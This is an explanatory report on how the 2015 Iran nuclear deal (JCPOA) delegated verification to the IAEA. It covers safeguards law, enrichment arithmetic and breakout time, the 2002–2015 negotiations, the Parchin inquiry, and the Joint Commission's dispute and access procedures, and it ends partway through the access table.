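# The Iran Nuclear Deal's Delegation of Verification to the IAEA

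## Background: nuclear safeguards and uranium enrichment

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement about its nuclear programme, in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union's foreign policy chief also took part. Iran accepted limits on how much uranium it could enrich and to what level, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions. They asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to monitor Iran's conduct and report what it found, instead of sending their own inspectors. This is delegated verification, in which the parties to a deal have a third body establish the facts about compliance. The IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, already had the right to inspect Iranian nuclear material under a 1974 agreement.

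According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the JCPOA is effectively no longer in force. The United States left the deal in May 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019, and in February 2021 Iran ended the monitoring specific to the deal. The IAEA has done almost no inspection work in Iran since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country. The JCPOA built on a much older body of nuclear law, and most of its provisions can be understood only in light of that law.

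### The treaty and the safeguards agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It counts five members as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts inspection. In exchange, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, provides for trade in equipment and know-how, and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Iran ratified it in 1970.

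The bargain is lopsided on inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states have only "voluntary offer" agreements, under which the state lists some civilian facilities and the IAEA picks from the list. The IAEA's findings on these states are correspondingly narrow. For 2024, they covered material in "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. So five of the six powers that negotiated with Iran in 2015 had no duty to accept comparable inspection at home.

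A non-nuclear-weapon state meets its own duty through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which gives the agency the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere in the country, to verify that none of it goes into weapons. The state first declares its inventory and provides design information for each facility, including the layout, the flow of material and how the operator keeps its accounts. Inspectors check that the facility matches this information. They then audit the material by taking the opening inventory, adding what has come in, subtracting what has gone out, and comparing the result with what they can count, weigh and sample. In a plant that handles gas or powder, the two figures never agree exactly because no measurement is exact, so inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the difference.

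The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists ways a state could cheat this audit, including falsifying records, borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Seals and cameras guard against much of this. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera records what moves through a storage hall while the inspectors are away. Together with inspections, they provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment are. If the record is interrupted, inspectors can take a new inventory, but they may never learn what happened during the gap.

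### Undeclared material

This kind of accounting can show that declared material is still where it should be, but it is much less useful for determining whether a state has other material. If a hidden plant used uranium that the state had never declared, the declared accounts would still balance.

The IAEA's mandate always covered undeclared material, since a comprehensive agreement applies to all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it, but the IAEA lacked the means to find it. In the early 1990s undeclared material and activities came to light in several states with comprehensive agreements, most notoriously Iraq, and in 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fell within its existing powers, but others needed new consent from each state. In May 1997 the IAEA approved a model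 text for obtaining that consent, the Additional Protocol.

A state with an Additional Protocol reports on matters the basic agreement leaves out, such as uranium mines and ore-processing plants, and gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones. The IAEA will draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, only where both agreements are in force. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2006.

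Even with the protocol, the IAEA's authority is weakest where there is no nuclear material. Designing a warhead takes computer models and tests with conventional explosives, and neither needs uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, said in a 2005 interview that the agency had no mandate to look for "every computer study on weaponization". The Congressional Research Service notes that member states still disagree about how far the agency's right of access extends to places where nuclear material may not be present.

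The other tool against secrecy, modified Code 3.1, requires states to report new facilities earlier. Under the original rule, a state had to provide preliminary design information on a new facility 180 days before nuclear material entered it. A government could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rule, as long as it reported the plant six months before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the IAEA's governing body changed the rule so that a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it or to authorise its construction.

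Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003 and announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. When its underground enrichment plant at Fordow became public in September 2009, Iran argued that it had not notified the IAEA late. That argument is weak because Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to these arrangements only if Iran and the IAEA both agree. But the consequence of the breach was unclear. In March 2009, the IAEA's legal adviser had described Iran's refusal to hand over design information for two reactors as "inconsistent with" its obligations, but said it was difficult to conclude that the refusal in itself amounted to non-compliance. The IAEA's governing body also used the phrase "inconsistent with" about Fordow that November, and again made no formal finding of non-compliance.

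### The IAEA as an institution

Those hesitations reflect how the IAEA divides its work. Its secretariat, under the Director General (since 2019 Rafael Grossi), employs the inspectors, analyses their samples and draws a yearly conclusion about each state. The secretariat answers to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states whose delegates vote as their governments instruct them. Under the IAEA's Statute, the inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can call on the state to correct the problem and can also report the non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can withdraw technical assistance and suspend a state's membership privileges. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon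 states, can veto them.

A technical finding has to pass through two political bodies, the IAEA's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council, before a state faces serious consequences, and either can delay the process. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement but gave it more time, and did not report the case to the Security Council until the following February.

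### How enrichment works

Most of the dispute with Iran has been about enrichment, and the physics explains why the negotiators fought over particular numbers. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), and only U-235 can sustain a chain reaction on its own. The enrichment level is the percentage of U-235. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to up to about 5%, while weapons designers prefer 90% or more. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched.

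Centrifuges separate the two isotopes by their slight difference in mass, because their chemical behaviour is almost identical. The physicist Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that an operator feeds uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) into a rotor that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Because a single machine enriches the gas so little, operators link machines into cascades, in which each machine passes the richer gas forward to the next and the depleted gas back to the previous one.

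The effort involved has its own unit, the separative work unit or SWU. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace the idea to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 gave every mixture of isotopes a "value" that depends on its concentration x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in. For a mass F of feed that a plant splits into product P and waste W, that is

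SWU = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f)

with masses in kilograms of uranium. Because no material disappears, F = P + W, and the U-235 must balance too: F·x_f = P·x_p + W·x_w.

The usual target in enrichment calculations is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which nobody can rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of contained U-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. The IAEA uses this figure for planning. It decides how often to inspect by combining the figure with an estimate of how fast a state could turn diverted material into bomb parts (one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, three to twelve months for uranium below 20%). Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the figure is neither the amount a bomb needs nor the minimum that would do, though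 it is often misread. Because the figure affects how often the IAEA inspects, lowering it would be expensive. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, and Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small.

Suppose a plant starts from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the waste. It needs about 6,062 kg of feed and produces 6,035 kg of waste, according to the balance equations. With V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, the formula gives about 5,360 SWU, which matches Barzashka and Oelrich's figure. Repeating the calculation with partly enriched uranium as the feed shows how much of the separative work has already been done at each enrichment level.

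| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | SWU still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 6,062 | 5,360 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 739 | 1,917 | 64% |
| 20% | 126 | 513 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 | 126 | 98% |

Enrichment percentages are a misleading measure of progress toward weapons-grade uranium. Going from 0.7% to 3.67% U-235 takes nearly two thirds of the work. Enrichment removes U-238, and natural uranium contains about 140 kg of it for every kilogram of U-235. At 3.67%, only 26 kg remain, at 20% 4 kg, and at 60% two thirds of a kilogram.

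Published estimates of how much of the enrichment work is done once uranium reaches 60% vary slightly with the assumptions. Holdren puts the share at 97% for a target of 93%. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, gives 99% for a target of 90%. The formula produces the same result if the operator leaves the waste at 20% U-235, which wastes material but reduces the work needed. Uranium enriched to less than 90% can also be used in a weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* argues that 60% uranium is already enough for a fairly compact explosive. Holdren agrees that it would work, but with about a quarter of the yield if a designer substituted it for weapon-grade uranium kilogram for kilogram.

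### The limits of 2015 and breakout time

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) contains dozens of restrictions, most of which have an expiry date. The time limits on those below began on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first required steps.

| Subject | Iran's commitment | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67% | 15 years |
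| Stockpile | At most 300 kg of UF6 at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main plant | At most 5,060 of the first-generation IR-1 type | 10 years |
| Fordow | No uranium enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Research with uranium | Four advanced centrifuge types only, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing of spent fuel and no additional heavy-water reactors | 15 years |

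Iran also agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak to a design that would not yield weapons-grade plutonium. It promised to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and seek ratification later, and to implement modified Code 3.1 for as long as its safeguards agreement remained in force. A Joint Commission of the parties would handle disputes, and a procedure nicknamed "snapback" could restore UN sanctions.

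The deal sharply cut the number of centrifuges in Iran. Before it, Natanz had held more than 16,000 and Fordow about 3,000, according to *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017). Iran stored the surplus machines under IAEA monitoring rather than destroying them. The main limits were practical for the IAEA to verify because an inspector can count centrifuges and weigh a stockpile, and a monitor on a pipe can measure the enrichment level of the gas inside.

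The negotiators chose the JCPOA's numerical limits with breakout time in mind. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the number and quality of the state's centrifuges and on the size and enrichment level of the uranium stock that feeds them. The JCPOA does not mandate a breakout time, but its limits would have kept Iran's at one year or more for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

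The formula roughly accounts for the one-year figure. The IAEA equates 300 kg of UF6 with 202.8 kg of uranium (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). At 3.67%, this contains about 7.4 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran could not have made enough material for a bomb from its permitted stock alone, however long the centrifuges ran. It would have had to enrich natural uranium for the rest, and the whole task would have taken about 4,400 SWU. Holdren puts the output of Iran's oldest centrifuges at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year each, so 5,060 of them would need between ten and thirteen months. This estimate is crude because it ignores the time needed to rearrange the cascades and the chance that Iran would reinstall machines from storage. Starting with enough 60% uranium, the same 5,060 machines would finish in nine to eleven days. The cap on the stockpile and its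 enrichment level therefore mattered at least as much as the cap on centrifuges.

Breakout time covers only the production of fissile material, not the work of building a weapon. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence estimated that this work would take about a year, though Iran could have done much of it while producing the material. Breakout time also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would see the activity. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government had judged Iran more likely to use a covert plant. A limit of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz offers little protection against that route, so protection depends on the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and national intelligence services.

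## 2002 to 2015: how states came to give the checking to the IAEA

### Exposure and sanctions

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme began in 2002, when an Iranian dissident group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water site at Arak without having told the IAEA. That alone was not clearly a breach, because the old reporting rule let a state keep an unfinished plant secret. More seriously, Iran admitted in 2003 that it had been developing enrichment for 18 years, including 12 years of work with lasers (Findlay 2024, *Iran and Nuclear Verification*), and that it had not declared all the nuclear material and activities involved.

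France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, negotiated with Iran, which agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment temporarily and sign the Additional Protocol. Iran applied the protocol until February 2006, filing its declarations on time and giving inspectors the access they asked for. In April 2004, for example, it declared a uranium mine at Gchine, which the IAEA later examined as a possible source for secret work. Findlay suspects that Iran stopped applying the protocol because it had proved too effective. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, instead connects the decision with the collapse of the European arrangement in 2005. Iran stopped in the same month that the Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council, which suggests that it was retaliating more than reacting to the protocol's effectiveness.

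Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran. They demanded that Iran suspend both enrichment and work on its heavy-water reactor, ratify the Additional Protocol and cooperate fully with the IAEA, and they imposed sanctions. The Council also affirmed that Iran had to take the steps that the IAEA's Board of Governors required. But Iran kept enriching, and by November 2013 it had about 15,400 first-generation centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz, of which about 8,800 were running.

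Even with the Security Council's backing, the IAEA also could not make Iran answer its questions about past weapons work. In November 2011 the agency gave its Board a detailed analysis of information that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device, and judged that information credible overall. Iran and the agency then held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 on how to resolve the matter. The talks produced nothing concrete, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

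### The interim deal as a trial run

The US and Iranian governments broke the deadlock by talking directly, at first in secret. US officials Puneet Talwar and Jake Sullivan held preparatory meetings with Iranians in 2011 and 2012 with Omani help, according to Al-Monitor's *Salehi interview conveys new details of secret backchannel* (2015). Higher-level talks followed in March 2013 under William Burns, the US deputy secretary of state, three months before Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president. Burns and Sullivan met Iranian officials at least five times that year. The last four meetings, all after Rouhani took office in August, produced much of the interim deal, according to an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, *How the Iran deal happened* (2013).

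Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, and Burns later wrote in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2015) that nobody could "wish or bomb away" that knowledge. He said the United States therefore sought to constrain the programme for a long time and to monitor it "with unprecedented intrusiveness". Accepting some enrichment made the inspectors' task harder. Findlay points out that a complete ban, where any activity is a violation, is much easier to verify than a limit on activity that continues.

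Iran and the six powers concluded the interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, on 24 November 2013, and it took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, agreed to install no more centrifuges at Natanz, and froze its stock of low-enriched uranium gas. It also halted the main work on the Arak reactor. In return it received limited sanctions relief, including permission to bring home $700 million a month from its oil sales. The states negotiated these terms among themselves and left the IAEA to verify them.

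The IAEA's inspectors already monitored the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and they could now look at the plants' video records every day, although the cameras still did not stream to Vienna. Iran also let them visit workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, centrifuge stores, and uranium mines and mills under "managed access", which sets conditions to protect sensitive information. Iran's basic safeguards agreement did not require access to some of these places.

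The most urgent task was dealing with Iran's uranium enriched to 20%. When the interim deal took effect, Iran had enough of it for one weapon if enriched further. Iran diluted part of this stock to 5% or less and turned most of the rest into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, or prepared it for that use. It had no equipment for turning the fuel back into gas. While the interim deal lasted, Iran built no new nuclear facilities and expanded none of its existing ones. In August 2015, *Verification in Iran* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2015) concluded that Iran had duly carried out its obligations. That month, the White House thanked the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, for the agency's work on the interim deal and expressed confidence that it could verify the full one (Price, 2015, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price*).

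The negotiators had allowed six months for a final agreement, but they missed deadlines in July and November 2014 and reached a framework only on 2 April 2015. The interim deal stayed in force until 16 January 2016. Over those two years, the IAEA showed that it could check numerical limits at known facilities, at a cost that Hibbs and Persbo put at about €1 million a month. The deal was a much weaker test of the agency's ability to find unknown facilities, because Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol at the time.

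### Why the parties chose the IAEA

American inspectors would not work in Iran under the JCPOA. The deal provides that Iran will generally accept inspectors from countries with which it has diplomatic relations, and the United States had cut relations in 1980. Thomas Shea, an IAEA inspector for more than two decades, noted in GBH's *Nuke inspectors gear up for Iran but Americans unlikely to be included* (2015) that Iran already accepted no Americans, although the United States paid a quarter of the agency's budget. Iran had also turned away inspectors of other nationalities. Findlay counts 38 inspectors Iran refused in the four years before 2010.

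The likely reason is fear of espionage. The Intercept, in *Susan Rice Won't Tell the Truth About Why Americans Can't Inspect Iran* (2015), traces the condition to the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s, when some of the American inspectors were spies. This is the article's inference, not something Iran said about the clause, but Iran did say it kept inspectors out of military sites because it feared foreign espionage.

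American officials accepted these conditions in public. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, told CNN that the IAEA would inspect "on behalf of the U.S. and the rest of the international community", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Bans U.S. Inspectors from All Nuclear Sites*. At a U.S. Senate committee hearing, one senator called verification perhaps the committee's greatest concern and objected that no Americans would be on the ground. Rice's phrase was politically helpful but legally imprecise because, as Hibbs and Persbo explain, the IAEA was not a party to the JCPOA and worked in Iran on its own legal authority. It had never been an agent of the United States, and an American request for its documents had no special standing.

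That independent authority was probably the strongest argument for the agency. Under its safeguards agreement, Iran already had to permit most of the work the JCPOA needed, so the negotiators only had to add powers to an existing right of entry. Hibbs and Persbo found that, apart from the inquiry into past weapons work and some monitoring tasks, the IAEA had already done nearly everything the deal required of it, in Iran and elsewhere.

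The agency also had people who understood the programme. By 2015 it had spent twelve years on the Iranian case, the longest and most complex of its kind it had handled, and its laboratories had analysed several thousand samples from the country. Its inspections in Iran cost about €12 million in 2013, more than in any other state except Japan. A new body would have had to recruit such specialists, most likely from the IAEA itself, and then negotiate with Iran over visas, equipment and confidentiality. The interim deal took effect only eight weeks after it was signed, too soon for a new inspectorate to be ready. After two years of satisfactory work by the IAEA, there was little reason to replace it. This argument against a new body is inferred from the circumstances; neither Burns nor Rice made it in the remarks quoted here.

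The same caution applies to Russia and China. Either could have vetoed the resolutions that ordered Iran to cooperate with the IAEA, but neither did. Both have seats on the agency's Board, where they can question its reports and vote on how to respond. They would have had no such influence over a team of American inspectors. It is reasonable to infer that they objected to the IAEA less than to any other inspectorate.

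Choosing the IAEA also meant accepting limits on inspection. In April 2015 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, spoke of "anywhere, anytime access", but by July the secretary of state, John Kerry, was denying that the negotiators had ever discussed it. Unnamed US officials told reporters that unrestricted inspection is possible only under military occupation. Hibbs and Persbo agree, and contrast Iran with Iraq after its defeat in the Gulf War, when the IAEA could inspect almost freely. Iran had not lost a war, and it negotiated on the premise that it kept its rights under the NPT. Other IAEA members also wanted to protect their own rights, so the JCPOA states that its provisions set no precedent for any other state.

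The Security Council endorsed the JCPOA in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, but the IAEA still had to agree to do the verification. On 25 August, its Board of Governors authorised Amano to verify Iran's commitments, provided that member states supplied the money.

### The separate inquiry into past weapons work

The six powers' own agreement largely excluded the question of whether Iran had once tried to build a bomb. Iran and the IAEA had been dealing with that question under a separate framework since November 2013. They agreed on 18 practical measures under that framework. Fifteen concerned Iran's declared programme, and Iran completed them all by the end of 2014. The other three concerned weapons work, and by July 2015 Iran had completed only one of them.

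On 14 July 2015, the day the JCPOA was agreed, Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed a separate document to settle the remaining issues, the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015). Iran would provide written explanations by 15 August, and the IAEA would reply with questions by 15 September. The two sides would complete all meetings and visits by 15 October, and Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December. Two further arrangements, one of them about the Parchin military complex, stayed confidential.

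The Iran Primer's *Iran and UN Watchdog Agree on Roadmap* reported that diplomats had indicated the assessment would come before sanctions relief. But the road-map committed Iran to steps and dates without requiring that its answers satisfy the inspectors. As Hibbs and Persbo point out, Iran would not apply the Additional Protocol again until Implementation Day, after the inquiry was over. Until then, the IAEA had only the safeguards agreement and whatever extra access Iran chose to grant.

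### The samples from Parchin

IAEA member states had told the agency that Iran installed a large cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder matched the design of a chamber for containing the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosive, enough to test how a bomb's core would compress. The IAEA first asked to visit the location in February 2012. Later satellite images appeared to show a shroud over the main building, new outer walls and a partly new roof. Iran also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

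The Associated Press transcribed a draft of the confidential arrangement in August 2015, and two officials told the agency that the final text was no different. Under the draft, which appears in Fox News' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran*, Iran itself would provide photographs, videos and environmental samples, including seven samples from inside the building. Iran would use its own authenticated equipment and the IAEA's containers and seals. Amano would then visit "as a courtesy by Iran".

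Opponents of the deal called this self-inspection. In Amano (2015), *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, the Director General rejected the charge but refused to publish the text, citing a legal duty of confidentiality that also covered hundreds of arrangements with other states. A month later, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano confirmed that Iranians had swiped the surfaces for samples, but said the IAEA had monitored the process and could vouch for the results. An Iranian spokesman said no IAEA experts had been present. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, inspectors had directed the work without being there.

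Amano's deputy for safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, defended letting Iran collect its own samples in the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). He said the IAEA had agreed to the sampling points, watched the work by video and still camera, and tracked it by GPS, and that it had let states take their own samples more than 40 times before. Olli Heinonen, who once held the same post, knew of no other case in which a state suspected of weapons work had collected the samples for the investigation. The two statements are compatible, since the technique was established but the IAEA was now using it in a state with an unusually strong motive to cheat.

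Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left behind, and new satellite images supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000. Samples that Iranians had swiped counted against Iran's explanation, which is some evidence that the procedure worked. But the samples could not show what Iran had done there. They included two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to indicate any use of nuclear material. The cylinder was gone, and the IAEA concluded that Iran's building work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything at the location.

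### The final assessment

Amano issued the assessment on 2 December 2015. The IAEA found that Iran had carried out a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and some further activities afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such activities after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material to them. The agency disagreed with Iran's account on several points.

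| Subject | Iran's explanation | IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | No coordinated weapons programme existed | A structure suitable for coordinating one was in place before the end of 2003 |
| Fast-acting detonators | Developed to prevent accidents with explosives | Relevant to a nuclear device, though civilian and conventional military uses were growing |
| Setting off explosive at many points at once | Developed for conventional weapons | Relevant to a nuclear device and to a small number of other uses |
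| Computer models of a nuclear device | Never made in Iran | Made before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but incomplete and fragmented |
| Building at Parchin | Storage of chemicals for explosives | Samples and satellite images do not support this |

The inquiry left large gaps. Iran declined to discuss some of its computer modelling, saying it concerned conventional weapons. The IAEA had learned nothing substantial since 2011 about attempts to buy equipment, preparations for a nuclear test or the firing system for a warhead. It still reported that Iran had completed every activity in the road-map on schedule. Findlay concludes that Iran never satisfactorily resolved the questions, and calls the outcome a "diplomatic fudge" that let the JCPOA go ahead. Iran could complete the road-map without resolving the questions because the road-map measured cooperation by meetings held and documents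 delivered.

In August, Hibbs and Persbo had identified two risks. If the IAEA declared the matter resolved without dispelling the suspicion that it had given way to the powers and Iran, it would lose credibility. If it reported frankly, Iran might abandon the deal. The agency went on to contradict Iran in writing, and Iran stayed in the deal. This is evidence of the agency's independence, but the parties had also made a frank report less likely to end the deal by attaching no penalty to its contents.

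Confidentiality drew the sharpest attacks from Congress. Two Republicans, Representative Mike Pompeo and Senator Tom Cotton, demanded the details of the IAEA's arrangements with Iran. The Arms Control Association responded in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, July 23*, under the heading "Let the IAEA Do Its Job". The Republicans' complaint was fair, since Congress was reviewing a deal without being able to read how inspectors would investigate its most sensitive subject. The IAEA's difficulty was just as real, because giving Iran's confidential arrangements to American legislators would have given other governments reason to doubt that their own would stay confidential.

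The limits on enrichment did not depend on a confession, which is the better argument for separating the inquiry from the deal. Iran denied ever having sought a weapon, and demanding that it admit otherwise might well have ended the negotiations. Findlay supposes that IAEA officials expected the JCPOA's stronger access to reveal more of the history eventually, as it partly did when inspectors investigated undeclared sites from 2019. But Iran had the most reason to answer while it was still waiting for sanctions relief. Inspectors who do not know which people and workshops took part in an earlier programme are also less likely to notice if it resumes.

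The Board adopted a resolution on the assessment on 15 December 2015 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*), and most sanctions ended a month later. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA had said in October that the agency could close the file "once and for all" (Tasnim, *IAEA Can Close 'Past, Present Issues' over Iran's Nuclear Case Forever*, 2015). Hibbs and Persbo had urged the Board to record that the agency kept its right to ask questions. The agency legally kept that right anyway because the safeguards agreement remained in force.

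## July 2015: who could inspect, judge and punish

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) provides only that the IAEA "will be requested to monitor and verify" the measures Iran accepted. The agency did not sign the JCPOA and had no vote in any body that the deal created. The parties kept the power to judge Iran's performance, through a Joint Commission, and left punishment to the UN Security Council and national governments.

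### From a request to a mandate

The parties' request did not bind the IAEA and needed two further steps to become a mandate. The first was *Resolution 2231* (2015), in which the UN Security Council asked the IAEA's Director General to verify Iran's commitments for the full duration of each. The Director General would report regularly to the IAEA's Board of Governors and, in parallel, to the Council, and also whenever there were reasonable grounds to believe that "an issue of concern" affected the deal. The Board still had a choice, because the Council used the verb "requests" here and kept "decides", its word for measures that UN members must carry out, mainly for sanctions.

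The second step was for the Board to authorise the work. In the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2015), dated 14 August, Amano asked for permission to do the work and to exchange information with the Joint Commission. The Board authorised it on 25 August, on condition that funds were available and the work followed the agency's standard safeguards practices. A Board resolution in December, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), then required a written report before each quarterly meeting. It also cancelled twelve earlier Board resolutions on Iran, effective the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps under the deal.

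That confirmation had unusual legal force because, under Resolution 2231, the old UN sanctions resolutions ended as soon as the Security Council received the IAEA's report, without another vote. The European Union and the United States promised to lift their own sanctions at the same time. A second round of relief was due in October 2023, eight years after the deal took effect on "Adoption Day", 18 October 2015, or earlier if the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. But no IAEA finding could bring back a sanction by itself.

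### Paying for the extra work

Amano put the additional cost at €9.2 million a year. The Additional Protocol accounted for €3.0 million of this and the deal's own measures for €6.2 million, including €2.2 million for inspectors. The IAEA's *Modifications to The Agency's Programme and Budget 2016–2017* (2015) left the total regular budget for 2016 unchanged and listed the whole sum as unfunded, so the agency had to ask member states for voluntary contributions. The secretariat already expected the contributions for the interim deal to run out by the end of September 2015.

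The work in Iran added only about 7% to the IAEA's regular safeguards budget for 2016, which the journalist Ilgar, reporting the agency's figures for the news agency Trend, put at €133.1 million. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, argued in *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal* that the true cost could be two or three times the agency's estimate. In September 2025 the IAEA still put the cost at only €10.4 million a year, but this doesn't disprove the higher estimate, because Iran had by then blocked the deal's own monitoring for more than four years. Voluntary contributions still covered €4.6 million of that, and the pledges would last only until the end of January 2026. Verification was meant to run for fifteen years or more, but it depended partly on money that donors could withhold in any year.

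### The Joint Commission

The Joint Commission had eight members: Iran, the six powers and the European Union, which also coordinated its work. *JCPOA Annex IV*, by the E3/EU+3 (the deal's name for the six powers and the EU) and Iran, gave each member one vote and required consensus for most decisions. The Commission met every quarter, or within a week if a member asked. Its proceedings were confidential unless it decided otherwise. According to the IAEA, Amano told the Board that the Commission was "a mechanism of the countries concerned". The agency could attend some meetings as an observer.

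Much of the Commission's work was setting the standards that inspectors would apply. For example, Iran could exclude some reactor fuel from its 300 kg uranium limit only if a Commission working group agreed that the fuel would be hard to turn back into gas. The IAEA would then check that Iran made the fuel by the approved process. The Commission also had to approve any new type of centrifuge before Iran built a prototype for mechanical testing.

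The Commission also reviewed Iran's nuclear-related imports. A state that wanted to sell Iran nuclear equipment, or certain goods with both nuclear and other uses, sent a proposal to the Security Council, which passed it to the Commission. A working group had up to 30 working days to consider it. A single objection blocked the sale unless two members referred the case to the full Commission, which needed consensus to approve it. If the Commission recommended approval, the sale went ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days.

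The parties delegated only part of the checking of these imports to the IAEA. The agency had access to the places where Iran used specifically nuclear goods, but the exporting state had the right to verify how Iran used dual-use goods.

The Commission also heard complaints first, and either side could bring one. It had 15 days to resolve a complaint, and foreign ministers could then take another 15. A three-member Advisory Board could give a non-binding opinion alongside the ministers' review or instead of it, and the Commission had up to five more days to consider that opinion. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied after these 35 days and regarded the problem as "significant non-performance", it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

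The Commission could discuss a complaint but could not dismiss it or clear the accused party by majority vote. A party could complain without an IAEA finding. The agency's reports would influence governments, but each government decided for itself whether another had broken the deal.

As before the deal, the IAEA's Board of Governors could also refer a breach of Iran's safeguards agreement to the Security Council, where the usual veto still applied.

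### The 24-day access procedure

Inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared plants. Access to undeclared places, including military sites, was more contentious, and the E3/EU+3 and Iran wrote a special procedure for it in Section Q of *Annex I*. The procedure was to last 15 years.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the clock starts | The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a place and asks for an explanation |
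| Day 0 | If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the IAEA requests access and gives its reasons in writing |
| Days 0 to 14 | Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern |
| Days 14 to 21 | If they fail, Iran consults the members of the Joint Commission, who can advise on the "necessary means" by consensus or by five votes |
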